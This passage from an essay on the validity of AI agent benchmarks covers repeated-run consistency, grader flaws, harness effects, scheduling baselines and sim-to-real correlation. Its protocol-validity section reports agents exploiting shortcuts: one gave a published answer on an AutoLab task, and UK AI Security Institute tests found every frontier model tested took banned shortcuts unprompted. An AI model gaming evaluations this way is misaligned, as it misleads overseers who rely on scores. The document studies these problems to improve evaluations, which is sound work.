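An average can also hide inconsistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google measured this directly by testing 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

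The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 86% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). All five solved every family at least once in four tries, so they were able to solve them but did not do so consistently.

A family apparently requires 16 correct answers, four for each of its four questions. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right in about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The actual average was 86%, which suggests that the errors were concentrated in a few families. The same kind of correlation means that 100 kitchens provide less information than 100 independent runs.

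These figures are not estimates of how often models make mistakes in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The questions also need a single answer, not a series of actions, so they don't involve the harness or give the model a chance to notice and correct a mistake.

The same scoring rule would be useful for simulated kitchens. In Robotouille, GPT-4o's best result on any one recipe was 8 kitchens out of 10. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reported one run per kitchen, with a setting that adds some randomness to the model's output, so they can't show whether the two failures came from harder kitchens or from chance. Running each kitchen several times would separate the two causes and show an employer how often the agent fails at a job it has already done correctly.

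## Scores gained or lost for the wrong reason

Repeated runs show how much a score varies by chance, but not whether it reflects the ability the benchmark is meant to test. An agent may pass a cooking test because the goal check accepts a raw patty, or fail because the check crashed. Both errors will recur even if the generator produces more kitchens.

### Two conditions for a valid score

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which rests on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded. For example, a task to cook soup while making a sandwich would lack task validity if the soup were already hot at the start, and would lack outcome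 validity if the grader checked only that there was a pot on the table.

"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" assessed ten widely used benchmarks for programming, cybersecurity, web browsing and similar work, none of them embodied. Seven violated task validity, the requirement that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Seven violated outcome validity, the requirement that the score reflect whether the task was done. All ten had gaps in their reporting. Only GAIA reported the score of a trivial agent, and only MLE-bench reported statistical significance.

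The clearest failure was in τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counts them as successes if the database stays unchanged. An agent that does nothing scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. A scheduling benchmark that includes impossible orders would have the same weakness unless it required the agent to report the problem. PM-Bench's F1 score avoids this because an agent that never acts completes no due tasks and scores 0.

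Errors can also make scores too low. In one section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of 46 tasks broke because the websites they relied on had changed. This lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points.

The seven benchmarks that violate task validity have flaws ranging from minor to serious. MLE-bench is included only because its prompt omits the versions of some software tools. τ-bench isn't included, although the paper uses it to illustrate task validity, because the detailed assessment lists its passes for doing nothing as a grading flaw. Some of the benchmarks may have been repaired since 2025.

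### Protocol validity

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what they call the protocol, which is everything between a task and its score, including what the agent can see and change, what feedback it gets and how the grader works. A protocol is valid if an agent needs the intended ability to score well.

The audit covered 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks. For each run, it checked whether the protocol made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it and whether it raised the score. Software picked out parts of the record that might matter, and a language model judged them. Further checks then compared each judgement with the agent's actions, its submission and the grader's output. Of 53 runs that people had labelled, the audit flagged 31, and 29 of those were real cases. It missed another 9, so it probably undercounts.

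Where a fair comparison existed, the researchers measured the inflation as

*G* = *S*(with the shortcut) − *S*(without it),

where *S* is the score. In one case an agent was supposed to summarise a chapter but read it and stopped, and the grader gave it full marks for an empty submission. Here *G* was 1, the maximum, although the agent had not tried to cheat.

The researchers also found a possible shortcut in 24 of the 36 tasks in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering work. The kitchen examples below are illustrative.

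| Source of the shortcut | Kitchen example | AutoLab tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Public answer | The best schedule is already published | 4 |
| Hidden state | The agent can see when future orders will arrive | 8 |
| Predictable generator | The rush always comes at the same time | 1 |
| Feedback | Repeated scores reveal what the grader wants | 0 |
| Evaluation pipeline | The grader gives credit for a dish nobody made | 11 |
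| None found | | 12 |

Hidden state and the evaluation pipeline account for 19 of the 24. Many of these tasks share the same few design faults, such as storing grading material where the agent can reach it. Keeping that material out of the agent's reach and generating new inputs for every scored run would fix many of the tasks.

A task can contain a shortcut that the agent doesn't use. The paper's abstract reports "exposures and reward hacking" in two-thirds of AutoLab's tasks, but its appendix shows only that two-thirds of the tasks had exposures. The appendix describes four cases in detail. In one, the agent used the shortcut by giving a published answer to a problem it was meant to solve by searching. In two others, it did the work properly.

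Shao and colleagues argue that such honest behaviour doesn't repair the benchmark. It shows how one agent behaved in one run, but a benchmark has to compare many agents, including future ones. A less able agent that takes the shortcut may rank above an honest one, and a more capable agent may find shortcuts that earlier ones missed. Researchers also can't assume that agents will be honest. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, all five frontier models examined took banned shortcuts without being prompted to cheat, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

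An agent can also follow the rules without using the ability the benchmark is meant to test. The GiG harness, for example, used Robotouille's own rules to preview the result of every possible action. This is acceptable in a test of planning with a known simulator, but it would invalidate a test of whether a model knows what each action does.

### Finding out what a score depends on

Removing one source of information at a time and rerunning the same tasks can show which abilities a score depends on. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) does this with 108 household tasks, mostly in kitchens. For example, an agent making coffee may find that the mug is dirty and that the sink is too full to wash it. The simulator places the agent in front of any object it asks for, so navigation doesn't affect the score. At each turn the model writes a complete plan, but the simulator carries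 out only the first action. The model then receives new images and learns whether the action succeeded.

The researchers also ran the tasks without images, and with either no feedback or messages that explained each failure. The table shows success rates for five of the nine models. Dashes mark conditions that the researchers skipped to save money.

| Model | Images | Text only | Images, failures explained | Text only, failures explained | Images, no feedback | Text only, no feedback |
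|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 36.1% | – | – | – | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8% | 21.9% | 66.4% | 41.4% | 55.2% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4% | 13.9% | 35.2% | 38.3% | 26.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.4% | 4.2% | 41.2% | 8.6% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 7.4% | 7.9% | 11.8% | 16.9% | 7.2% | 3.0% |

Seven of the nine models tested on AsgardBench at least doubled their success rate when given images. On EmbodiedBench's household tasks, by contrast, GPT-4o did about as well without images. But Opus 4.5 still solved more than a third of AsgardBench's tasks without images, so the benchmark doesn't always require vision.

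Explanations of failures partly made up for the lack of images. Qwen3-VL did better with text and explanations (38.3%) than with images and simple feedback (32.4%). An agent told that a mug must be in the sink before it can be cleaned doesn't have to see where the mug is. An agent could therefore score well on a benchmark with such messages mostly by reading them. Kimi-K2.5 scored slightly lower with detailed feedback, although Microsoft's *AsgardBench* announcement reports that it helped all the models. Scores varied between identical runs, so this small drop may be due to chance.

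Removing the images hides several things from the agent at once, including whether the mug is dirty, where it is and whether the last action worked. The drop in scores shows that agents used the images, but not that they used them to revise their plans. A more direct test would compare tasks that are identical except for whether the mug starts clean or dirty.

AsgardBench doesn't test scheduling, because under its instructions the agent doesn't need to wait for food to cook. But the method of removing one factor and leaving the tasks unchanged can also be used for scheduling, as in Gaia2's instant mode, which removed latency.

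### False failures

An agent that works correctly but slowly can fail because it reaches a step limit. AsgardBench normally stops an agent after 1.5 times as many steps as the task's known solution takes, or twice as many if the agent is still trying new things. The known solution comes from a program with perfect knowledge of the scene, so an agent that has to look for a mug and discover that it is dirty may need extra steps.

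The weaker models often failed because they repeated themselves or kept trying impossible actions, while the stronger ones mostly ran out of steps. Tupini and colleagues acknowledge that some agents might have succeeded with more steps. A benchmark could instead let every run continue to a generous limit and report the success rate at 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 times the length of the known solution. Readers could then distinguish slow agents from agents that cannot do the task.

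A benchmark can also record a failure without checking the work. In AOS-Bench, where computer tasks arrive as a stream, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found 153 scores of zero for which the grader had never run. They excluded the ten tasks responsible, plus another whose grader lacked a required access key.

Most of these graders were designed to run in a separate environment with its own testing software. When the researchers combined the tasks, the graders ran in the agent's environment, which lacked that software. The researchers had checked each task by running a reference solution and then the grader, but some reference solutions installed the missing software. One task passed this check and still produced 50 false zeros. Excluding the faulty tasks moved Kimi K3 from the second-smallest loss on heavy workloads to the fourth-smallest.

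Another fault in the benchmark caused failures that looked like bad multitasking. Three tasks required agents to write their answers to the same file, which the graders read only after the whole workload had ended. Five medium workloads contained two of these tasks. Agents could pass either task alone, but in 75 runs no agent passed both. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues kept these tasks and estimate that the fault lowered each system's medium stream score by at least 3.9 to 6.4 points. Claude Opus 5 scored 1.8 points lower on the medium stream than on individual tasks, so this fault could explain its entire loss.

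Running all the reference solutions together before grading any of them would have revealed the conflict. A kitchen benchmark needs the same check if two orders use the same plate or counter.

### The effect of the harness

A model may also score badly because of the software around it, called the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, on another benchmark, the same model scored 52.1% with one harness and 57.8% with another, even though the first used 65 times as many input tokens.

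Sometimes a score is misleading because of how researchers connected the harness to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. It also reports that a harness that helps one model may hurt another. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), Kimi K3 scored about 7 points lower in Claude Code than expected from the average scores for that model and that harness. AOS-Bench ran each model in only one harness, so its results can't show how much of a system's performance came from the model.

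In AsgardBench, a small visual aid in the harness had a large effect. When the agent picks something up, the object appears at the bottom of the image and can look as if it is resting on a table, so the researchers drew a translucent hand over it. Without the hand, GLM-4.6V's success rate fell from 30.6% to 15.7%, even though the instructions then explained that held objects would appear to float.

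Some differences between harnesses are no larger than the differences between identical runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested GPT-4o with four harnesses on 15 tasks. The model's success rate varied by up to 27 percentage points, or four tasks, between harnesses, but repeating an identical run could shift a score by 13 points. Researchers should therefore run each harness more than once before they credit it with an improvement.

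The harness also affects rankings, more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well rankings of the same models agreed across harnesses, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing research, though both are uncertain. Researchers comparing models should therefore use several harnesses.

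### Checks for a scheduling benchmark

A scheduling benchmark needs to compare agents with both an optimal schedule and a simple scheduling rule. *SLAB* (2026), a study of factories that make building modules, shows why. A module has to wait between some steps, and it doesn't use a workstation while it waits. The table gives the makespan for one order of five modules.

| Schedule | Without waits | With waits |
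|---|---|---|
| Optimal, from a constraint solver | 100 hours | 198 hours |
| First come, first served | 113 hours | 206 hours |
| First come, first served, planned without the waits and then delayed to fit them | – | 243 hours |

With waits, the simple rule takes only 8 hours longer than the optimum, or 4%. An agent that finishes in 206 hours looks impressive beside the 243-hour plan, but it has done no better than first come, first served. This order can therefore show whether an agent takes the waits into account, but hardly distinguishes a good scheduler from a simple rule. Researchers could choose orders with a larger gap and report how much of it the agent closes:

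(*M*(simple rule) − *M*(agent)) / (*M*(simple rule) − *M*(optimal)),

where *M* is the makespan. The result is 0 for an agent that only matches the rule, 1 for a perfect schedule and negative for an agent that does worse than the rule.

For large problems, a solver may not be able to prove that a schedule is optimal. *DynaSchedBench* (2026) compares each schedule with the best one observed for the same problem. This is practical, but an agent can get a near-perfect score just because nobody has found a much better schedule.

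The simple rule that agents are compared with should also suit the benchmark's scoring. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026) tested a scheduler for computing jobs from autonomous vehicles. The scheduler completed 90.2% of the urgent jobs on time, more than any other method. But it completed 83.4% of all jobs, slightly less than the 84.9% completed by a rule that takes the earliest deadline first and assigns jobs to machines at random. If a benchmark's score depends on meeting deadlines, a greedy rule that ignores them would be too easy to beat.

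Researchers can test whether delays make the tasks hard by running the same tasks without the delays and comparing each result with the optimum for that version. In the factory example, the delays add 93 hours to the simple rule's makespan but 98 to the optimum. Relative to the optimum, the rule therefore does better with delays (1.04 times as long) than without (1.13 times). An agent that does equally badly in both versions probably has some other problem, such as losing track of which station is free.

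Finally, researchers should run an agent that always finishes one job before starting the next. If it passes most of the tasks, as Robotouille's step limit may allow, a high success rate doesn't show that an agent can overlap jobs. They should also test a fixed limit on concurrent jobs, since a limit of two did nearly as well as GLM-5.3's best policy in AOS-Bench.

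## Whether a simulated score predicts a real one

A benchmark that passes all these checks may still poorly predict performance outside the simulator. To measure this predictive power, called criterion validity, researchers have to test the same people or systems both in the simulator and outside it. Psychologists have done this with simulated cooking, and roboticists have begun to do it with robot arms.

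### Cooking on a screen and in a kitchen

The Breakfast Task, which the psychologists Craik and Bialystok introduced in 2006, tests how well people schedule. A person cooks five virtual foods on a touch screen and tries to have them all ready at the same moment. Eggs take 5.5 minutes, coffee 4, sausages 3.5, pancakes 3 and toast 2. Meanwhile, the person sets as many places as possible at a virtual table. A bar falls as each food cooks, but no alarm sounds when it reaches zero, so the person has to keep checking. In the hardest version, each food and the table have separate screens.

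A food that takes *p*ⱼ minutes should start at 5.5 − *p*ⱼ, so the eggs start immediately, the coffee at 1.5 minutes, the sausages at 2, the pancakes at 2.5 and the toast at 3.5. A person who started everything at once would also finish in 5.5 minutes, so the makespan alone would not reveal the mistake of having the toast ready 3.5 minutes before the eggs.

In *Cooking breakfast after a brain injury*, Tanguay, Davidson and colleagues (2014) gave the task to 22 people with brain injuries and 22 healthy people. The patients' cooking times were further from the ideal, their foods finished further apart in time, and they set fewer places at the table. Four patients never cooked one of the foods in the hardest version. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in total time.

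The patients had all attended a rehabilitation centre, where they cooked a real meal once a week for three to five people. They chose their own menus, had about 60 to 90 minutes, and worked without interruptions from other residents. A neuropsychologist and a counsellor later used the centre's reports to rate each patient's speed, use of helpful strategies and independence on four-point scales, and their ratings agreed closely.

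Sixteen patients had complete records. The researchers combined their results on the Breakfast Task into one score, in which a higher number meant worse performance:

0.4 × (average error in cooking time) + 0.4 × (spread of finishing times) − 0.2 × (places set) + 20.

This score had almost no correlation with independence in the kitchen (−0.075, *p* = 0.783), whereas a task that predicted real cooking would show a strong negative one. Patients' own ratings of their ability to prepare meals correlated with both the staff's ratings (0.536) and the Breakfast Task (−0.594).

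With 16 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the main correlation runs from roughly −0.55 to 0.45, so a moderate relationship may still exist. Tanguay and colleagues point out that their ratings of real cooking were coarse, and that real cooking requires chopping and pouring as well as planning. The patients may also have taken the computer test long after they cooked the meals, since the study accepted anyone who had attended the centre in the previous three years. The delay probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the patients' own ratings came from around the time they left the centre and still correlated with the test.

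Another explanation is that the centre taught patients to use timers, simplify recipes and limit how many things they did at once. These strategies counted in their favour in the ratings, but the Breakfast Task doesn't allow them. Similarly, a benchmark that tests an agent without its usual alarms and task list may measure an ability that the agent hardly needs at work.

Scores on the Breakfast Task distinguished patients from healthy people but did not show which patients cooked well. Scores from a simulated kitchen may likewise distinguish a weak model from a strong one without helping an employer choose between two strong ones.

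### The same breakfast in both places

Simulated and real scores agree better when the two tasks are nearly identical. In *The role of sense of presence in expressing cognitive abilities*, Palombi, Galli and colleagues (2023) asked 16 adults to make toast with butter and jelly and a cup of coffee with milk and sugar. Each person did this once with real objects and once in virtual reality, in a balanced order, during one two-hour session. The virtual table had the same objects in the same positions as the real one.

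Participants' results in virtual reality correlated with their results in reality at 0.745 for the number of steps completed correctly and 0.886 for the number of errors. Participants were 20 to 80 years old, and older people made more errors in both settings, which could have raised the correlations. Adjusting for age with the published figures lowers them only to about 0.65 and 0.84. The sample is as small as Tanguay and colleagues', so these estimates are also uncertain.

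Small inefficiencies, however, such as reaching towards the wrong object, did not correlate significantly between the two settings (0.416). The software was too sensitive to hand movements to detect these inefficiencies accurately. Palombi and colleagues cite an earlier touchscreen version of the test, whose scores correlated with real performance at 0.47. They suggest that the headset explains the difference between the two versions' results, though the two studies tested different people.

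These results support a narrow prediction, from one virtual breakfast task to the real version of the same task a little later. The real task also took place at a laboratory table under instructions and required little scheduling. Tanguay and colleagues attempted a harder prediction, from a five-minute task to whole meals that patients had planned themselves. Most employers would want the harder prediction, because they can't build a simulation of every job an agent might do.

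### Errands and deferred tasks

The Multiple Errands Test takes place in a real shop or hospital. Shallice and Burgess devised it in 1991 because some patients with damage to the front of the brain did well on standard tests but struggled in everyday life. Participants have to buy several items, find and write down information, and be at a certain place at a set time, while obeying rules such as spending as little as possible.

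In *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, Antoniak, Clores and colleagues (2019) adapted the Multiple Errands Test for large department stores. At the suggestion of experts, they added an interruption in which the shopper is asked to pick up a store flyer and hand it over at the end, which also creates a deferred task. They tried the test with 14 healthy adults in Toronto, and two observers gave almost the same scores. This supports the reliability of the scoring, but they did not compare the scores with how the shoppers functioned in daily life.

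Kirkham, Kooijman and colleagues (2024), in *Immersive Virtual Reality–Based Methods for Assessing Executive Functioning*, cite evidence that results on the Multiple Errands Test agree with daily functioning, including carers' reports of it. That evidence comes from errands in real places. Virtual versions are easier to standardise, but Antoniak and colleagues warn that people perform differently in virtual and real settings, so a virtual version needs its own evidence that its results agree with daily functioning.

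Researchers often don't collect evidence on whether a simulated score predicts a real one. Kirkham and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of virtual-reality tests for planning, attention and similar abilities, and found that researchers usually checked the new tests against traditional ones. But two tests can agree because they share a fault. The review also cites a finding that traditional tests accounted for only 18% to 20% of the variation in people's everyday ability to plan and control their actions, which makes them an imperfect standard.

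Cooking simulations have the same gap. In *The cooking task*, Doherty, Barker and colleagues (2015) made a tablet version of a cooking task in which the cook can pause a dish, and food burns or goes cold. They compared the scores of 46 healthy adults with their results on standard tests of intelligence, planning and prospective memory, but not with their real cooking. The study therefore doesn't show whether letting food burn made the task a better predictor of real cooking.

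One study of Virtual Week, the board game that PM-Bench adapts for agents, also tested people in ordinary life. In *Cognitive and neural plasticity in older adults' prospective memory following training* (2015), Rose, Rendell and colleagues trained 23 healthy older adults on the game for 12 hours over a month and compared them with 32 others, who had music lessons or no training. Before and after the month, everyone had to telephone the laboratory from home at four set times without using a reminder.

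The trained group's total error on these calls fell from 30.0 minutes to 12.8, while the other group's rose from 17.4 to 23.4. The trained group also became faster at five practical tasks, such as counting change and reading medicine labels. But it did not improve more than the others on the Breakfast Task, so getting better at remembering things for later evidently didn't help people time the task's five foods.

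The study did not assign people to groups fully at random, and the trained group began with much larger errors on the calls, so some of its improvement may have happened without the training. The result also concerns the effect of training, so it doesn't establish that people who score well on Virtual Week are generally more reliable at home. It supports PM-Bench even less directly, because a person who forgets an errand in the game may forget one at home for the same reason, but an agent system may keep its tasks in a database in one setting and not in the other.

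### Measuring agreement

Roboticists usually compare simulated and real scores across several models, with three measures. The Pearson correlation shows how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. If model *i* scores *x*ᵢ in reality and *y*ᵢ in simulation, with averages x̄ and ȳ, then

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)(*y*ᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(*y*ᵢ − ȳ)²).

Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the models. If *d*ᵢ is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models with no ties, then

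*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement and are near 0 when there is no relationship.

The mean maximum rank violation measures how costly the ranking mistakes are. For each model, it takes every other model that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it and finds the largest gap in real performance. It then averages these gaps over all the models, so 0 is the best result. Here is an invented example:

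| Model | Real success | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 35% | 45% | 90% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 50% |

Each simulator puts one pair of models in the wrong order, so both have a rank correlation of 0.5. Simulator A swaps two models whose real scores differ by only 5 percentage points, and its rank violation is (5 + 5 + 0)/3 ≈ 3 points. Simulator B ranks model 2 above model 3, although model 3's real score is 45 points higher, and its rank violation is (0 + 45 + 45)/3 = 30 points. The Pearson correlations are 0.98 for A and −0.24 for B.

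Simulator A would be useful for choosing a model, but it overstates every success rate by 10 to 20 points, and none of the three measures penalises that error. A model that scored 60% in simulator A would succeed only 40% to 50% of the time in reality, which is too low for a company that needs at least 60%.

### Robots tested in simulation and in reality

The robot studies evaluate policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with thousands of simulated rooms and compares its results with earlier tests of real robots. For picking up objects, where the real tests included 752 tasks from a shared project called RoboArena, simulated and real scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlations for opening and closing things such as drawers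 were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials.

The real trials took place in different rooms from the simulated ones. The researchers used RoboArena's partial-credit scores for the real trials, but counted a simulated trial as a success if the robot lifted the object by at least 1 cm. The benchmark could still predict which policies were better, but because of these differences, its percentages are not estimates of real success rates.

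The gap between two policies can depend on how the instructions are worded. In the simulation, the policy π0 was 14% behind its successor π0.5 with some instructions, but within 1% of it with phrases that were more common in a dataset both had trained on. A simulator may therefore reproduce the real ranking with some instructions but not others.

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed software that turns a short video of a real place into a simulated copy. They copied six real scenes, then ran each policy 20 times in every real scene and 50 times in its copy. The Pearson correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 and was at least 0.81 in every scene.

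Before the simulated tests, however, the researchers trained each policy a little further on about 350 demonstrations from 15 other simulated scenes. Without this fine-tuning, the policies could still do some of the tasks, but the correlation was too low to rank them accurately. The fine-tuning apparently helped the policies cope with small visual differences, such as missing shadows, but too much of it lowered the correlation again.

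Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) report a far worse result for PolaRiS in *SimFoundry*. They tested five kinds of policy on seven tasks, without fine-tuning any policy on simulated data. Their own simulator achieved a mean Pearson correlation of 0.911 and a rank violation of 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The correlation for PolaRiS was more than 0.59 lower, or below about 0.32.

The two papers disagree less than these figures suggest. Jain and colleagues obtained the 0.9 with fine-tuned policies, and their test without fine-tuning also gave poor results. Ranawaka and colleagues show that a simulator can do well without fine-tuning, though they chose the tasks on which they compared their system with its rival. Researchers who report a correlation between simulated and real scores should state how they prepared the models, since the same simulator can appear excellent or nearly useless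 depending on that preparation.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three older simulators with 1,115 trials on a real robot. Five policies attempted nine tabletop tasks under changes to the images, layout, instructions and objects. With changed images, the real ranking from best to worst was GR00T N1.7, π0.5, π0, GR00T N1.6 and π0-FAST. The simulator VLA-Arena ranked them π0.5, π0-FAST, π0, GR00T N1.7 and GR00T N1.6. The squared differences in rank add up to 9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9 = 20, so

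*ρ* = 1 − (6 × 20)/(5 × 24) = 0.

With reworded instructions, the same simulator reproduced the real ranking exactly. Its average over the four kinds of change was 0.575, which isn't representative of either result.

The table puts the studies side by side. They used different policies and tasks, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Simulator | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Rank violation |
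|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoSpaces, picking only | 0.96 | 0.98 | – |
| SimFoundry | 0.911 | – | 0.018 |
| PolaRiS, after fine-tuning | 0.9 | – | – |
| PolaRiS, without fine-tuning | Below about 0.32 | – | – |
| REALM, after extra fine-tuning | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.015 |
| REALM, before extra fine-tuning | 0.785 | 0.700 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.128 |

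Rankings of five policies are also weak evidence on their own, because a simulator that ordered them at random would reach a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

### Good rankings and wrong success rates

A simulator can rank policies correctly even when their success rates change. In one experiment, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* replaced a banana in REALM with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot or a cucumber. The success rates changed with the object, but the ranking stayed the same.

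This is enough for a developer who wants to know whether a new version is better than the last one, but an employer deciding whether to use an agent needs to know how often it will fail. Researchers can fit a straight line to the scores of models tested both in simulation and in reality, then use it to predict another model's real score. The typical error of that prediction is √(1 − *r*²) times the standard deviation of the real scores. If *r* = 0.9 and the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, the typical error is about 9 points, so an agent predicted to succeed 90% of the time could easily succeed only 80% of the time.

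Prediction becomes harder when all the candidates are good. Jain and colleagues found that nearly all their policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, the older robot benchmark, although their real performance ranged from poor to good. A high correlation across strong and weak models may also hide a low one among the strong models alone. If simulated scores in the smaller group have only a fraction *u* of the original spread, a standard formula gives the correlation within that group:

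*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

With *r* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.46. The formula assumes the same straight line fits all the models equally well, so the result is only a guide, but it is still a reason for caution about a kitchen benchmark on which the leading agents differ by a few points.

### From robot arms to schedules

The robot studies mainly test short physical skills, such as putting a marker in a cup. Ranawaka and colleagues included some tasks with several steps and found that scoring each step separately raised their average correlation from 0.90 to 0.95. But none of the four studies measures how well an agent uses the time while food cooks, or whether it returns to a job after an interruption, so their high correlations can't be assumed to hold for Robotouille or PM-Bench.

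The causes of disagreement between simulated and real scores are probably different too. When Jain and colleagues combined a real robot's movements with simulated images, they found that the images caused most of the error. Robotouille's language-model tests describe the kitchen in text, so better graphics would not make their scores more predictive. Its weaknesses are more likely to be that cooking times are predictable and that the clock stops while the model generates its response. Scores from a simulated office might not predict performance in a real one because nobody in the simulation changes a request or answers late.

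One idea from the robot studies could help find such weaknesses. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* checks whether the same disturbances cause trouble in simulation and in reality. For each policy, it gives the least harmful disturbance a value of 0, the most harmful a value of 1, and the others a value in between:

sensitivity = (best success rate − success rate with this disturbance) / (best success rate − worst success rate).

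On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most on average, followed by changes in layout and then changes to the images. REALM reproduced this order and also had the best average agreement with the real rankings. In VLA-Arena, layout changes were the most harmful. With three simulators, the evidence that reproducing this order goes with better agreement on rankings is only suggestive.

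A scheduling benchmark could use the same check for late orders, interruptions and broken equipment. Suppose an agent completes 80% of real orders when some arrive late, 60% when somebody interrupts it and 40% when a stove fails. On a scale from 0 for the least harmful condition to 1 for the most harmful, the sensitivities are 0, 0.5 and 1. If interruptions severely hurt the agent in simulation but a stove failure hardly affected it, the benchmark would lead developers to work on the wrong problem, even if it ranked agents correctly overall.

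### A paired test of scheduling

A direct test would give the same agent systems matching jobs in a simulated kitchen and a real one. To keep clumsy robot arms from affecting the result, a person could carry out each agent's commands exactly as given in both kitchens. The agents would run on the same servers and with the same tools as in deployment.

The real jobs should include some that the simulator does not copy exactly. If the agents made only the same burgers in both kitchens, a high correlation would support the kind of prediction Palombi and colleagues tested. Using new recipes and a different kitchen would be closer to what Tanguay and colleagues attempted. Besides the final success rate, researchers should compare measures such as how long dishes waited, how many orders the agents never started and whether they resumed interrupted work. The virtual breakfast predicted errors well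 but small inefficiencies poorly, and a simulated kitchen could have similarly uneven results.

A study of whether simulated scores predict real ones would need more agents than most robot studies have used. If ten agent systems showed a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.95. With 30 systems, it would run from about 0.62 to 0.90. Ten versions of one model in the same harness would provide less evidence than ten unrelated systems, because the versions would tend to fail in the same ways.

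## What these benchmarks can show about agent autonomy

Autonomy here means working unattended for long periods with acceptable results. Until researchers run paired tests of scheduling, employers have to judge an agent system's autonomy from other evidence. A score from a small simulated world can support several claims weaker than autonomy, and each stronger claim needs more evidence.

### From one failure to a day's work

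The table lists five claims from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Example |
|---|---|
| This system fails here | GPT-4o with ReAct completes 11% of Robotouille's asynchronous tasks |
| One design beats another here | AgileThinker outscores the planning agent when a game speeds up |
| A particular mechanism causes the failure | GPT-5 misses deadlines in Gaia2 because generating its answers takes too long |
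| The system has the general ability | The agent can schedule |
| The system can work unattended at a real job | The agent can manage a restaurant's orders for a whole shift |

To show that a system fails at a task, researchers need a solvable task, a working grader and enough runs to rule out bad luck. The result applies to the model, harness and settings tested.

Benchmarks also need to give two designs the same model, tasks, step limit and token budget to show that one is better. Even then, scores may rank systems correctly without showing how much better one is, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out. A rise in success rate from 10% to 20% and a rise from 80% to 90% are both 10 points, but the first removes a ninth of the failures and the second removes half.

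A claim about a mechanism requires an experiment that changes only the suspected cause. Gaia2's instant mode did this for latency. Robotouille compared performance with and without cooking delays, which was the right design, but it used too few runs to be convincing. Researchers should also repeat the experiment in a second environment, since latency may matter on a simulated phone and hardly at all in a slow board game.

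An agent with a general ability to schedule should do well in several unrelated environments, such as a kitchen, a hospital ward and a print shop, including ones unlike anything in its training. Its results should depend on how hard the scheduling is rather than on details such as where objects are placed. A single test can be misleading. In ParaCook, GPT-5 scheduled well in the version without a map but often failed in the full kitchen.

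Evidence that a system can work unattended must come from the job itself, or from a simulation whose scores are known to predict performance in that job. Success rates are not enough, because a person may have helped. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. An employer would also want to know how long the agent ran between interventions, how much harm its mistakes did and whether it noticed them.

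### Why a pass and a failure mean different things

A failure alone does not show whether the model lacked the ability, the harness withheld information it needed, or the answer came too late. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led a general index of AI ability but took more than four minutes to produce its first token. At that speed, it could not take a pan off the heat within three minutes on a continuous clock, however well it could schedule. The same model might succeed at a lower reasoning setting.

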